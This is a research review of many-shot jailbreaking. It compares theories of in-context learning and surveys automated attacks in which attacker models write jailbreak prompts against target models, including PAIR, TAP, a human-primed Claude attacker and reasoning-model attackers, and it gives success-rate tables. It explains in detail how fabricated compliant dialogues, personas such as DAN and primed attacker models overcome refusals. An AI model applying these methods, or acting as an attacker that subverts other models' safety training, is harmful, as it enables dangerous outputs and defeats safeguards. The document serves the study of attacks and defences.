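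Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that the correctness of the labels in a prompt's examples hardly affected performance. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. Replacing correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The models still performed much better with randomly labelled examples than with no examples.

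Other features of the examples mattered more. Performance mostly fell by 3 to 16 points when the researchers replaced the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere. When they replaced the labels with random English words, it fell by 5 to 16 points if the model had to produce the label itself. Showing only the inputs or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no examples, or worse. The researchers concluded that the examples mainly show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are possible and how the two are laid out. The model already knows from its initial training that "dull" goes with "negative".

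Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, replied that the averages hid large differences between tasks. They fitted a straight line to each model's accuracy against the share of correct labels, and used its slope to measure sensitivity. In their own set-up, the slope averaged 0.309 over 17 classification tasks, so getting half of a prompt's labels wrong would lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On one hate speech task, the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels reached 80 points for the model GPT-J.

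The disagreement is partly about which comparison to make. In a two-label task, labels that are always wrong follow a consistent rule, the reverse of the truth, while random labels follow no rule. A model that learns from the pairs will apply the reversed rule and get nearly everything wrong, so always-wrong labels are a harsher test. Min and colleagues also ran such a test and found that the examples still helped, although GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification.

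The choice of tasks and methods explains more of the disagreement. Yoo and colleagues found that the tasks least sensitive to wrong labels tended to be those the model did poorly on even with correct labels. Wrong labels can't lower performance much when the model is already close to guessing, so averaging over such tasks makes labels look unimportant. Sensitivity was also lower when the prompt described the task in detail, and when the researchers used a method that works backwards from each possible label to the input. The two teams ended up closer than their titles suggest. In the later version of their paper, Min and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between datasets and cite the reply. Correct labels do matter, but how much depends on the task, the model and the prompt.

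In a fabricated dialogue, the harmful request takes the place of the film review and the compliant answer takes the place of the label. Dai and Patel point out that if examples mainly teach a format, harmful and harmless ones should be more nearly interchangeable. In three of their four models they weren't. This result fits the view of Min and colleagues as well as it fits that of Yoo and colleagues, because replacing a harmless example with a harmful one changes the kind of request in the prompt, and Min and colleagues had found that the kind of input matters a great deal.

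A closer equivalent of random labels would be to shuffle the answers, so that each harmful request gets a compliant answer to a different one. If the attack still worked, the model would be responding to the presence of harmful requests and compliant answers, not to how they are paired. Min and colleagues didn't test long written answers, but they describe a related result by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh on multi-step reasoning problems. Giving each example the reasoning from another made models perform much worse, while mistakes such as wrong equations did less damage. If fabricated dialogues behave the same way, shuffled answers should weaken the attack, but on-topic answers with factual errors might not.

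Min and colleagues say that a model that ignores the pairing hasn't, in the strict sense, learned a new task, because the examples only bring out an ability it already had. Bringing out an existing ability may be enough for a jailbreak, since before its safety training a model would continue a harmful text much as it would any other. The examples only have to make answering a harmful request more probable than refusing it.

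## Theories of in-context learning and what they predict

A hundred fabricated exchanges make a harmful answer more probable than ten do, and a theory of in-context learning should explain why. Researchers have suggested that the model infers what kind of text it is reading, that the examples act like temporary fine-tuning, and that certain components of the model copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. These theories predict different effects when an attacker adds harmless examples, reorders the examples or keeps adding harmful ones.

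### Inferring what kind of text it is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trace in-context learning to the model's pretraining. A document usually keeps to one subject and one form, so a model predicts the rest of it better if it infers early what sort of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows a name. If a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the biography concept will continue with "Polish". Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, but the examples still fit a biography better than most other text.

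Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under one concept ÷ their probability under the other)

Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, this kind of inference leads to the best available prediction as the number of examples grows. The model must have learned the concept behind the examples and must give it some initial probability. The concept must also differ enough from every other concept to outweigh the confusion caused by the unnatural jumps between examples. The weight of the rival concepts then shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

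The proof applies to an artificial language generated by simple random processes, not to English. Small networks trained on such a language showed in-context learning, which depended on the training data containing the hidden concepts. Longer examples also helped, because a request provides information about the concept even apart from its answer. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that the kind of input in the examples matters a great deal.

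### An invented case

Suppose there are only two concepts, an assistant that refuses harmful requests and an assistant that complies. Before any examples, the odds on the complying assistant are 1 to 1,000. Each fabricated exchange is 1.5 times as probable if the assistant complies, so after n exchanges the odds are 1.5ⁿ to 1,000. They are about even after 17 exchanges, since 1.5¹⁷ is about 985. If safety training cuts the initial odds a hundredfold, reaching even odds takes about 28 exchanges.

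| Exchanges | Probability of a complying assistant | After training cuts the odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 5% | 0.06% |
| 17 | 50% | 1% |
| 28 | 99% | 46% |
| 40 | 99.99% | 99% |

In both columns, little happens for a while and then the probability rises steeply. Claude 2.0 behaved roughly like this on harmful requests.

The case also shows why lowering the initial odds is a weak defence. Each further hundredfold cut requires only about 11 more exchanges, and an attacker could overcome odds of 1 to 10²⁰ with about 114. Weakening the evidence works much better. If training reduced the factor from 1.5 to 1.1, the attacker would need about 72 exchanges from the original odds, and with a factor of 1 no number would be enough.

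A factor of 1.5 is surprisingly small. If a refusing assistant complied with one harmful request in 1,000, a single compliant exchange should multiply the odds by 1,000 and make them even at once, but Claude 2.0 needed dozens of exchanges. Either the model updates much less on each exchange than it should, or it also gives weight to another explanation, such as that someone made the dialogue up.

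Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used harmful requests and personality questions to fit a Bayesian formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after the instruction tuning that turned it into a chat model. Unsafe behaviour had a lower initial probability after the tuning, but enough examples still made it the dominant concept. The researchers conclude that the tuning changed the initial odds but left the model's knowledge of the behaviour intact. Anil and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude, where further training moved the intercept of the power law but didn't reduce its exponent.

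This may not be true of all safety training. When Arora and colleagues fine-tuned small models on an artificial language, heavier training also changed the probabilities the models gave to examples of each concept. Preference optimisation changed these probabilities for every concept, including the favoured one. The team suggests that real instruction tuning may mostly change the initial odds because developers use far less computing power for it than for pretraining.

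### The late part of the curve

Once the odds pass even, the invented case no longer matches the power law that Anil and colleagues measured. If the complying assistant always gives the harmful answer and the refusing assistant never does, going from 17 to 34 exchanges divides the answer's negative log-likelihood by about 700, and going from 34 to 68 divides it by about a million. Under the power law, every doubling divides it by the same number, provided the floor is zero.

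Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, slow the fall by discounting the evidence:

log(odds) = b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the logarithm of the initial odds, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of the evidence and α is the discount. When α is 0, the formula reduces to the simple case. When α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so four times as many examples count only twice as much.

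The table compares the simple case with a version in which α is 0.5 and γ is set so that the odds are still even at 17 exchanges. The last column is a power law with an exponent of 0.5 that starts from the same point. All the numbers are negative log-likelihoods.

| Exchanges | Simple case | Discounted evidence | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 34 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 68 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
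| 136 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.000003 | 0.25 |

The discount helps a lot but doesn't produce a power law, because each doubling still has a larger effect than the one before. It also changes the advice to developers somewhat, since a hundredfold cut in the initial odds now raises the number of exchanges needed from 17 to 47 rather than to 28.

The discount on later examples doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. In the simple Bayesian model, the hundredth example counts as much as the first. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount to match power laws that others had measured, so it doesn't explain those laws.

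The formula of Arora and colleagues takes a different approach. It allows for the fact that even a complying assistant would give any particular answer only some of the time:

probability of the next answer = (ρ₊·p₊^(kn+1) + ρ₋·p₋^(kn+1)) ÷ (ρ₊·p₊^(kn) + ρ₋·p₋^(kn))

The initial probabilities of the right concept and its rival are ρ₊ and ρ₋, and the probabilities of an example under each are p₊ and p₋. The number of examples is n, and k measures how much the model learns from each one. As n grows, the predicted probability approaches p₊ instead of 1, so the negative log-likelihood levels off at a floor. It still approaches the floor exponentially, but over a limited range the curve can resemble a power law.

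On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as the power law, with an average error of 0.163 compared with 0.168. A logistic curve with no theory behind it did slightly better, at 0.160. The Bayesian formula did best at forecasting. When the team fitted each formula to only the first 5 per cent of the points from small models trained on an artificial language, the Bayesian formula's error on the rest was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law.

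These errors don't show what happens late in the curve, because the team calculated them from probabilities rather than their logarithms. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.999999999 are almost equal, but their negative log-likelihoods differ by a factor of a million. Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian, since formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

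Other Bayesian analyses allow a slower decline. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports an upper bound of log(N)/τ on the error, where N is the number of components in the mixture being learned and τ is the length of the context. The error could also fall faster than this, so the bound doesn't predict a slow decline.

### Adding to the examples from inside the model

Bigelow and colleagues also tested a prediction that doesn't follow from the power law. If examples change the log odds of a concept, another influence on the same concept should add to those log odds. For the other influence, they used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs. They calculated the pattern by taking the average activity for answers that fit a persona and subtracting the average for answers that don't.

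The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and steered the model towards or away from each persona at different strengths. Steering added a term to the log odds in proportion to its strength. The model adopted a persona after fewer examples when steered towards it, and after more when steered away. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting. It also predicted the number of examples at which the model would adopt the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

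This is good evidence that examples and steering act on something in common. It doesn't test whether the formula can predict results for prompts with more examples, because the researchers held out steering strengths, not numbers of examples. The formula also applies only within a limited range, since very strong steering made answers no better than chance, however many examples the prompt contained. With another small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

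### Harmless examples and their order

Dai and Patel's mixed prompts are a harder test for the Bayesian account. Both a refusing and a complying assistant would help with a soup recipe, so a harmless example should not change the odds between them. The results for OLMo 3.1 32B match this prediction, but harmless examples made Llama and Gemma less likely to comply with a harmful request.

A small change can accommodate this. Suppose an ordinary conversation about soup is 1.2 times as probable with a safe assistant as with an unscrupulous one. In the invented case, 16 harmful examples multiply the odds by about 660 and 48 harmless ones divide them by about 6,300, which leaves them at a tenth of their starting value. This fits the result for Llama, which complied less often with that mixture than with no examples. But a ratio of 1 would fit OLMo, and a ratio below 1 would fit the slight increase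 in GPT-OSS-20B. Because the ratio can be chosen after the fact to fit all three outcomes, the theory hasn't predicted any of them. Researchers could test it by estimating the ratio from one set of prompts and using it to predict the results for another.

The order of the examples is a bigger problem for a simple Bayesian model. Multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product, so the model predicts equal compliance wherever the harmful examples appear. But three of the four language models complied most often when the harmful examples came last. A Bayesian model could give recent examples more weight if it assumed that the speaker may change partway through a text, but the formula of Bigelow and colleagues doesn't assume this.

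The account better explains the effect of the examples' topics. Examples that are all about discrimination fit a narrow concept, such as an assistant that writes essays on that subject, as well as they fit the concept of an assistant that complies with everything. Varied examples rule out the narrow concepts. This would explain why Anil and colleagues found that varied examples carried over to questions about deception but examples about discrimination didn't. Llama tends to copy a label while still refusing, so it must also track the layout separately from whether the assistant complies.

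### A theorem about behaviour that remains

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned a similar argument into a general result. They write a model's probabilities for all possible text as a mixture:

model = w × (ill-behaved part) + (1 − w) × (well-behaved part)

They score every sentence from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness. The theorem has these assumptions:

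- The weight w is above zero, so training has reduced the bad behaviour without removing it.
- The ill-behaved part has a negative average score.
- The parts stay distinguishable. However much ill-behaved text has already appeared, the next sentence of it favours the ill-behaved part by at least a fixed amount on average, measured in logarithms.

Under these assumptions, some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly on average as its ill-behaved part, and the proof shows how to build that prompt. The theorem generalises the arithmetic that gave 17 exchanges in the invented case, where w is about 1 in 1,000 and the fixed amount is log 1.5.

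Further results extend this to common protections, though some need stronger assumptions. A fixed safety instruction at the start of the prompt gives only limited protection, because an attacker can outweigh it with a longer prompt. Limiting the length of each message doesn't help if the attacker can spread the prompt over a conversation. Generating several answers and choosing the safest doesn't guarantee a safe one.

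In experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that reinforcement learning makes bad behaviour easier to distinguish from good. That could undo the benefit of lower initial odds. If training cut the initial odds a hundredfold, but each exchange then multiplied them by 2 instead of 1.5, the attacker would still need only about 17 exchanges.

The theorem applies only to the model, not to a separate filter, and the prompt it requires may be too long for the context window. Its assumption of lasting distinguishability is also stronger than the evidence supports. In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, each new example adds less evidence than the last, with no fixed minimum. The total still grows without limit if α is below 1, so the attack eventually succeeds. If α were above 1, the total would have an upper limit, and low enough initial odds would protect the model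 permanently. A developer therefore needs to know how quickly the evidence from each new example shrinks, but the theorem assumes it stays above a fixed minimum.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

The second theory likens examples in a prompt to training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues apply it to many-shot jailbreaking in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026). They argue that processing harmful exchanges changes the model's calculations much as fine-tuning on them would, although the stored weights stay the same.

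Part of this is a mathematical identity. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, attention layers gather information from earlier text and other layers then process it using fixed weights. Let A be what attention passes on for the final request alone, ΔA what the examples add to it, and W the weights of the next layer:

W·(A + ΔA) = (W + ΔW)·A, where ΔW = W·ΔA·Aᵀ ÷ ‖A‖²

A model with examples in its input and its original weights gives the same output as one with no examples and suitably changed weights. One can therefore always describe the effect of a prompt as a temporary change in weights.

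The identity also holds for unrelated text, such as a weather report, so it doesn't show that the change resembles training on the examples. Chen and colleagues take that resemblance from earlier work on in-context learning. They define the model's activity after the examples as the activity that a small training step would produce, then approximate the effect of that step. Their derivation therefore assumes the resemblance rather than demonstrating it. The formula also divides the total by the number of examples. Taken literally, it predicts that 16 similar examples would move the model about as far as one, unless the size of the training step also grows.

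Their measurements are more useful. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful exchanges before the same harmful request in prompts for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They then projected each model's activity at the end of the request onto two dimensions, chosen to capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless requests. With one exchange, the activity lay among the harmful requests. It moved steadily toward the harmless requests as exchanges were added, and lay among them with 16.

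This drift fits both the theory and the Bayesian account. If the log odds correspond to a position along some direction in the model's activity, as Bigelow and colleagues assume, accumulating evidence would produce the same movement. Repeating the measurement with harmless exchanges of the same length would show how much of the drift comes from the harmful content of the original exchanges. It's also unclear whether the projection tracks whether the model recognises harm, whether it is about to refuse, or both, because these models normally refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones.

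The theories differ more clearly on harmless examples. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning even on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. If in-context examples worked like fine-tuning, harmless ones should also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Dai and Patel found this effect in OLMo after supervised fine-tuning alone, and very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B, but found the opposite in Llama and Gemma. The comparison is loose because the harmless data differed, but it counts against a close equivalence between in-context learning and fine-tuning.

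The theory also has difficulty explaining why an example's position matters. As part of a defence based on their theory, Chen and colleagues added one example of a refused request to prompts with 32 harmful exchanges. Without the refusal, the attack succeeded on 63.5 per cent of HarmBench requests for Llama. The rate was 58 per cent with the refusal at the start, 42.5 per cent with it in the middle and 4.2 per cent with it after the final request. If each example made a small update and these simply added up, position wouldn't matter. Real fine-tuning can favour the most recent data, so a fuller version of the theory might account for some of the effect.

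The proposed explanation would still have to account for how the refusal example works when it comes after the request. It requires the example to move the activity at the request back to the harmful side. In models such as Llama, activity at each point depends only on the text up to that point, so a later example can affect the answer but not the activity at the earlier request.

### Components that copy

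A third line of research looks for the parts of the model that carry out in-context learning. Attention layers contain units called heads, each of which picks out certain earlier text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more probable. If an unusual surname follows "Dr" early in a story, such a head makes the same surname more likely after the next "Dr". A looser version could find earlier points where the assistant began to speak and make the same kind of opening more probable.

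Anil and colleagues analysed two mechanisms based on induction heads in a simplified mathematical model, and both produced power laws like those the researchers had measured. This is an advantage over the discounted Bayesian formula, which assumes the power law. Because both mechanisms produce power laws, the shape of the curve can't show which one a real model uses, if either. The researchers left testing this in real models to future work.

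Copying could also explain why Llama used the examples' label even when it refused, if some components copied the opening while others controlled whether it complied. Copying less obviously explains why a model would write detailed answers on topics the examples never mention.

Dai and Patel summarise a more abstract theory from Hendel and colleagues (2023), in which the model compresses the examples into a task vector, a pattern of activity that represents the task independently of the request that follows. This would explain how the effect of examples carries over to a new topic. But if the vector represented only "answer the request", harmless examples should produce it just as harmful ones do. To explain the results for Llama, Gemma and OLMo, the vector would also have to represent what kind of request the assistant has been answering.

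A side experiment by Bigelow and colleagues, however, suggests that examples in a prompt do more than push a model's activity further in one fixed direction. The researchers calculated steering patterns from prompts that already contained examples, expecting these to work at least as well as patterns from single questions. But after they made all the patterns equally strong, the ones from longer prompts had a weaker effect, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

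Halawi and colleagues (2024) studied where in a model misleading examples take effect. As Dai and Patel report, the influence appears in the late layers and is associated with "false induction heads", which copy the misleading answers. For jailbreaks, this raises the possibility that the earlier layers still represent a request as harmful and the copying overrides the refusal afterwards. The drift measured by Chen and colleagues could instead mean that the model stops representing the request as harmful. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by separating the signal for harmfulness from the signal for refusal and measuring the harmfulness signal at each layer.

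Arditi and colleagues, whose work Dai and Patel also summarise, found that refusal depends on a small set of directions in the model's activations, and that removing those directions suppresses refusals. Examples and personas might both work by weakening this refusal signal, whatever else they change.

### Whether a persona changes the same thing

The Bayesian account extends to superior-model personas. A claim that the assistant has no restrictions could raise the odds of the complying assistant, as examples do. If a claim multiplied the odds by 50 in the invented case, about 7 exchanges would be enough instead of 17. Repeating the claim should add little evidence, whereas every new exchange adds some.

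The account suggests why a famous persona might stop working. If a model learns in training that the name DAN almost always comes with a jailbreak attempt, the name becomes evidence for a situation in which the assistant refuses, and the model becomes less likely to comply. This would fit the later tests of GPT-3.5, in which prompts containing that name mostly failed.

Research on how models represent personas offers some support. The steering experiments show that a pattern of internal activity can make a model answer as a psychopath would, and that its effect adds to that of examples. Choi and Li (2024), another study Dai and Patel summarise, found that examples can steer a model's persona. Wolf and colleagues report that Llama models' internal representations of text form separate clusters for good and bad behaviour. But Bigelow and colleagues derived their steering patterns from answers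 that showed a trait, not from a sentence announcing it. The missing experiment would test whether describing a persona in words moves the model's activity in the same direction as examples do, and whether the two effects add in the log odds.

Wang and colleagues come closest to this, although they studied defences. They gave several models either a role prompt describing a safe and helpful assistant or a task prompt with an instruction to produce safe answers. They then added a few examples of safe behaviour and tried six jailbreaks, including DAN. The examples raised the rate of safe answers by 2.0 per cent on average with the role prompt, but lowered it by 6.6 per cent on average, and by as much as 21.2 per cent, with the task prompt.

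Wang and colleagues give a Bayesian explanation of the first result, in which the description and the examples both favour the same safe assistant. The gain is small, though, and two unrelated influences that both favour safety could also produce it. The second result doesn't follow from the Bayesian account, since examples of safe behaviour should help with either prompt. The researchers therefore add another mechanism, in which the examples draw attention away from the instruction. The study provides some indirect evidence of a link between descriptions and examples, but it doesn't show that a claim of superiority changes the same hidden variable.

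Under the rival explanation, competing objectives, the model follows the instruction to play the character, whatever it infers about the assistant. If a prompt describes an unrestricted assistant but doesn't tell the model to play it, the Bayesian account predicts that the description will still have an effect, while competing objectives predicts that most of the effect will disappear.

### Where meta-prompting fits in

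Meta-prompting doesn't require any such change in the target, because the finished prompt may contain neither a persona nor a fabricated dialogue. In-context learning happens earlier, in the attacker model, which uses the record of its previous attempts to write a new prompt.

| Technique | What the target reads | Where in-context learning comes in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated dialogue | examples of compliance | in the target | more examples have more effect, and the curve resembles those for harmless tasks |
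| Superior-model persona | a description and instructions | in the target, in a broad sense, if descriptions and examples change the same variable | indirect |
| Meta-prompting | whatever the attacker model writes | in the attacker model, if it learns from earlier attempts | the design of methods such as PAIR, which revise a prompt after each failure |

The attacker model also uses its context differently from the target of a many-shot attack. A target with a hundred compliant answers in its context only has to continue the pattern, but an attacker model with ten failed prompts has to infer why they failed so that it can avoid repeating them. A component that merely copied earlier text would make the attacker model worse. If the attacker model learns from its history, it should find a working prompt in fewer attempts than the same model starting afresh each time.

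## Experiments with models that write prompts against other models

Meta-prompting can mean asking a chatbot how to get around its own refusals, asking one model for a prompt and pasting it into another, or having a program run the two models in a loop. Nearly all the experiments study this loop, which produces enough attempts to measure.

A chatbot asked about its own refusals can offer only an untested suggestion. It has no record of its safety training to consult, so its explanation may reflect what people have written about chatbots more than how it works. Bad suggestions matter less in an automated loop, which tries each one on the target.

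### Language models as testers

Before ChatGPT's release, Perez, Huang and colleagues had a language model write questions for DPG, a DeepMind chatbot, and used a classifier to find the offensive replies (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, 2022). Some harmless questions drew highly offensive answers. In one generated conversation, the questioning model led DPG into offensive replies without using any offensive language itself. Some question templates drew offensive remarks about groups of people far more often than others. The team also searched the replies for contact details.

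This was mostly a search for any bad reply. A jailbreak search is narrower, because the goal is to find wording that gets the target to answer one request it has refused.

### The loop in PAIR

PAIR, a 2023 method by Chao and colleagues, runs an automated loop with an attacker, a target and a judge model. After each failure, the attacker receives the prompt, the target's answer and the judge's verdict, assesses the attempt and writes a new prompt. The attacker keeps the whole history in its context, but the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

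Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful requests, with the open-weight model Mixtral as the attacker. For comparison, they also tried ten popular prompts from JailbreakChat. The last column shows the average success rate of those ten prompts.

| Target | PAIR's success rate | Average queries per success | Ten shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | 17% |
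| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 | 0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | – | 0% |

The comparison between PAIR and shared prompts is uneven because PAIR could try up to 90 prompts on each request, while each shared prompt was a fixed text.

The query counts also exclude failed requests. Against GPT-4, PAIR used an average of 23.7 queries for each of its 48 successes and 90 for each of the other 52 requests. Dividing all the queries by the successes gives about 121 per jailbreak, which was still very few for the time. GCG, which uses a model's weights to compute strings of mostly meaningless text, needed about 256,000 queries per request and succeeded on 56 per cent of requests against Vicuna.

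Chao and colleagues gave the attacker model three kinds of instruction. With the role-play instruction alone, it found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks for Vicuna, so the finished prompts were often the same general type as those ChatGPT users had been sharing.

### Whether the attacker learns from its failures

A long history gave PAIR's attacker a small advantage at best. Most successes came on the first or second prompt of a run, and later attempts added less and less, so PAIR used many short runs instead of a few long ones. In runs of more than 50 attempts, performance dropped because the attacker got stuck in a loop.

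However, the attacker may still have learned something, even though its successes came early. Attacks on the easy requests succeed first, so only hard requests are left by the third attempt, and the success rate per attempt would drop even if the prompts were improving.

The evidence that demonstrations help the attacker is clearer. The attacker's instructions normally include a few example prompts, and removing them lowered the success rate against Vicuna from 93 to 76 per cent. Removing the written assessments lowered it to 87 per cent. That smaller drop may be due to chance, because the unaltered set-up scored 93 per cent in this test and 88 per cent in the main experiment.

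### What tree search added

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR with a method called TAP. At each step, the attacker writes several versions of a prompt instead of one. A judge model discards those that have drifted from the original request, the target answers the rest, and the best-scoring prompts go on to the next step. The team compared the two methods on 50 requests with Vicuna as the attacker. The numbers in brackets are average queries per request, this time including failures.

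| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% (47.1) | 84% (22.5) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

TAP succeeded more often and with fewer queries against the three OpenAI models. Against Claude 3 Opus, it succeeded more than twice as often but used about twice as many queries. Neither method succeeded often against Llama 2.

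The researchers then removed one part of TAP at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without branching, the success rate fell from 84 to 48 per cent, even though they repeated the search to make up for having fewer prompts. Without discarding, it fell to 72 per cent, a difference of only six requests, but the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Branching therefore accounts for most of the extra successes, and discarding for most of the reduction in queries.

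This efficiency applies only to queries sent to the target, since the attacker still has to generate the discarded prompts and the judge still has to evaluate them. An outsider attacking a commercial service might care more about queries to the target, because those are the only ones the provider can see.

### When the attacker refuses

A model with safety training may refuse to write jailbreaks, just as it refuses other harmful requests. Chao and colleagues compared three attacker models in PAIR, with Vicuna as the target. Mixtral succeeded on 88 per cent of requests, Vicuna itself on 78 per cent, and GPT-3.5 on only 69 per cent, although they list GPT-3.5 as by far the largest of the three. They suspect that its safety training hindered it, though it also had more trouble producing prompts in the required format.

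*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) treats the attacking model's refusal to help as the first obstacle. An experienced red-teamer at the data company Scale AI persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help attack other models. The team then placed the saved conversation before every later run, so the attacking model began each run with an exchange in which it had already agreed. The same conversation worked unchanged on other companies' models. Sonnet still sometimes refused, usually while planning its first attack.

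After this preparation, the attacker worked without human help. It planned an approach, held a conversation of several turns with the target, received a verdict from a separate judge and tried again with its earlier failures in view. (The judge had to be separate because the attackers too often counted harmless answers as successes.)

The team first compared attacker models on 50 requests, with GPT-4o as the target. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually succeeded on nearly all 50, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded on at most 20 per cent. GPT-4o complied when told to attack but wrote poor prompts, and the June 2024 version of Sonnet mostly refused. A good attacker must therefore both comply and write effective prompts, and compliance can differ greatly between versions of a model released months apart.

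Most of these attackers needed at least six rounds to be useful. This looks more like learning from failure than PAIR's results do, but each round also gives the attacker another chance to succeed.

The two best attackers then tried all 200 standard HarmBench requests.

| Target | Gemini 1.5 Pro attacking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacking | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
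| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 91.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 81.5% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 14.5% | 29.5% |

(The paper's abstract swaps the two figures for GPT-4o.) An attacker could make ten attempts with each of nine strategies, so these are success rates per request after as many as 90 conversations. Such figures also depend heavily on the set-up. PAIR's rate on GPT-4o is 78 per cent in the TAP experiment but 39 per cent in the HarmBench results that Kritz and colleagues took from earlier work.

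In two cells of the table, a model attacks another copy of itself. Gemini was a better attacker than Sonnet against both targets, by 9.5 percentage points each time. If the models had special insight into their own refusals, Gemini's lead should have been larger against Gemini than against Sonnet. The experiment shows no sign of such insight, which is a reason to doubt the value of asking a chatbot about its own weak points.

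Kritz and colleagues point out that an attacker might find it easier to make a model write jailbreaks than to make it answer a dangerous question. The attacker could then use that model to get past the safety training of another copy of it. This worked with Gemini, which got its other copy to answer 91 per cent of the requests. Sonnet could also be made to write jailbreaks, but the target copy resisted most of them.

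### Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, so a reasoning model acting as an attacker can plan there without the target seeing the plan. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four reasoning models attack nine targets in ten-turn conversations, using 70 harmful requests. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with harmless talk and escalate. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, which required detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

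The study's best-known figure, an overall success rate of 97.14 per cent, means that 68 of the 70 requests received a score of 5 in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If each pairing had only a 10 per cent chance of success on each request, independently of the others, the overall rate would still be about 98 per cent. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, repeats the figure without this explanation, which makes the attack sound nearly certain to work on any model.

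The results for separate attackers are more informative, though each still combines nine targets.

| Attacker | Requests with a 5 from at least one target | Average score of all replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 0.55 |

The targets differed even more. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring answer to only 2 of the 70 requests, whichever model attacked it. The rate was about a third for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's o4-mini, 61 per cent for GPT-4o and 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. The conversations raised the scores, since the averages were all below 0.6 when the researchers put the requests to the targets directly.

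Grok 3 Mini has the highest average score because it kept prompting for more after the target first complied. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped at that point. DeepSeek-R1 did so partly because it began to refuse once it detected that the jailbreak had worked. Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential for such attacks. They base this on a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a model without this kind of reasoning, attacked the same targets and received a top-scoring reply only 4 times in 900. But its average score of 0.89 was higher than that of Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. Kritz and colleagues had great success with Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model, although their attackers had many more attempts and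 a human-written preparation. Reasoning may help an attacker, but these results suggest it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

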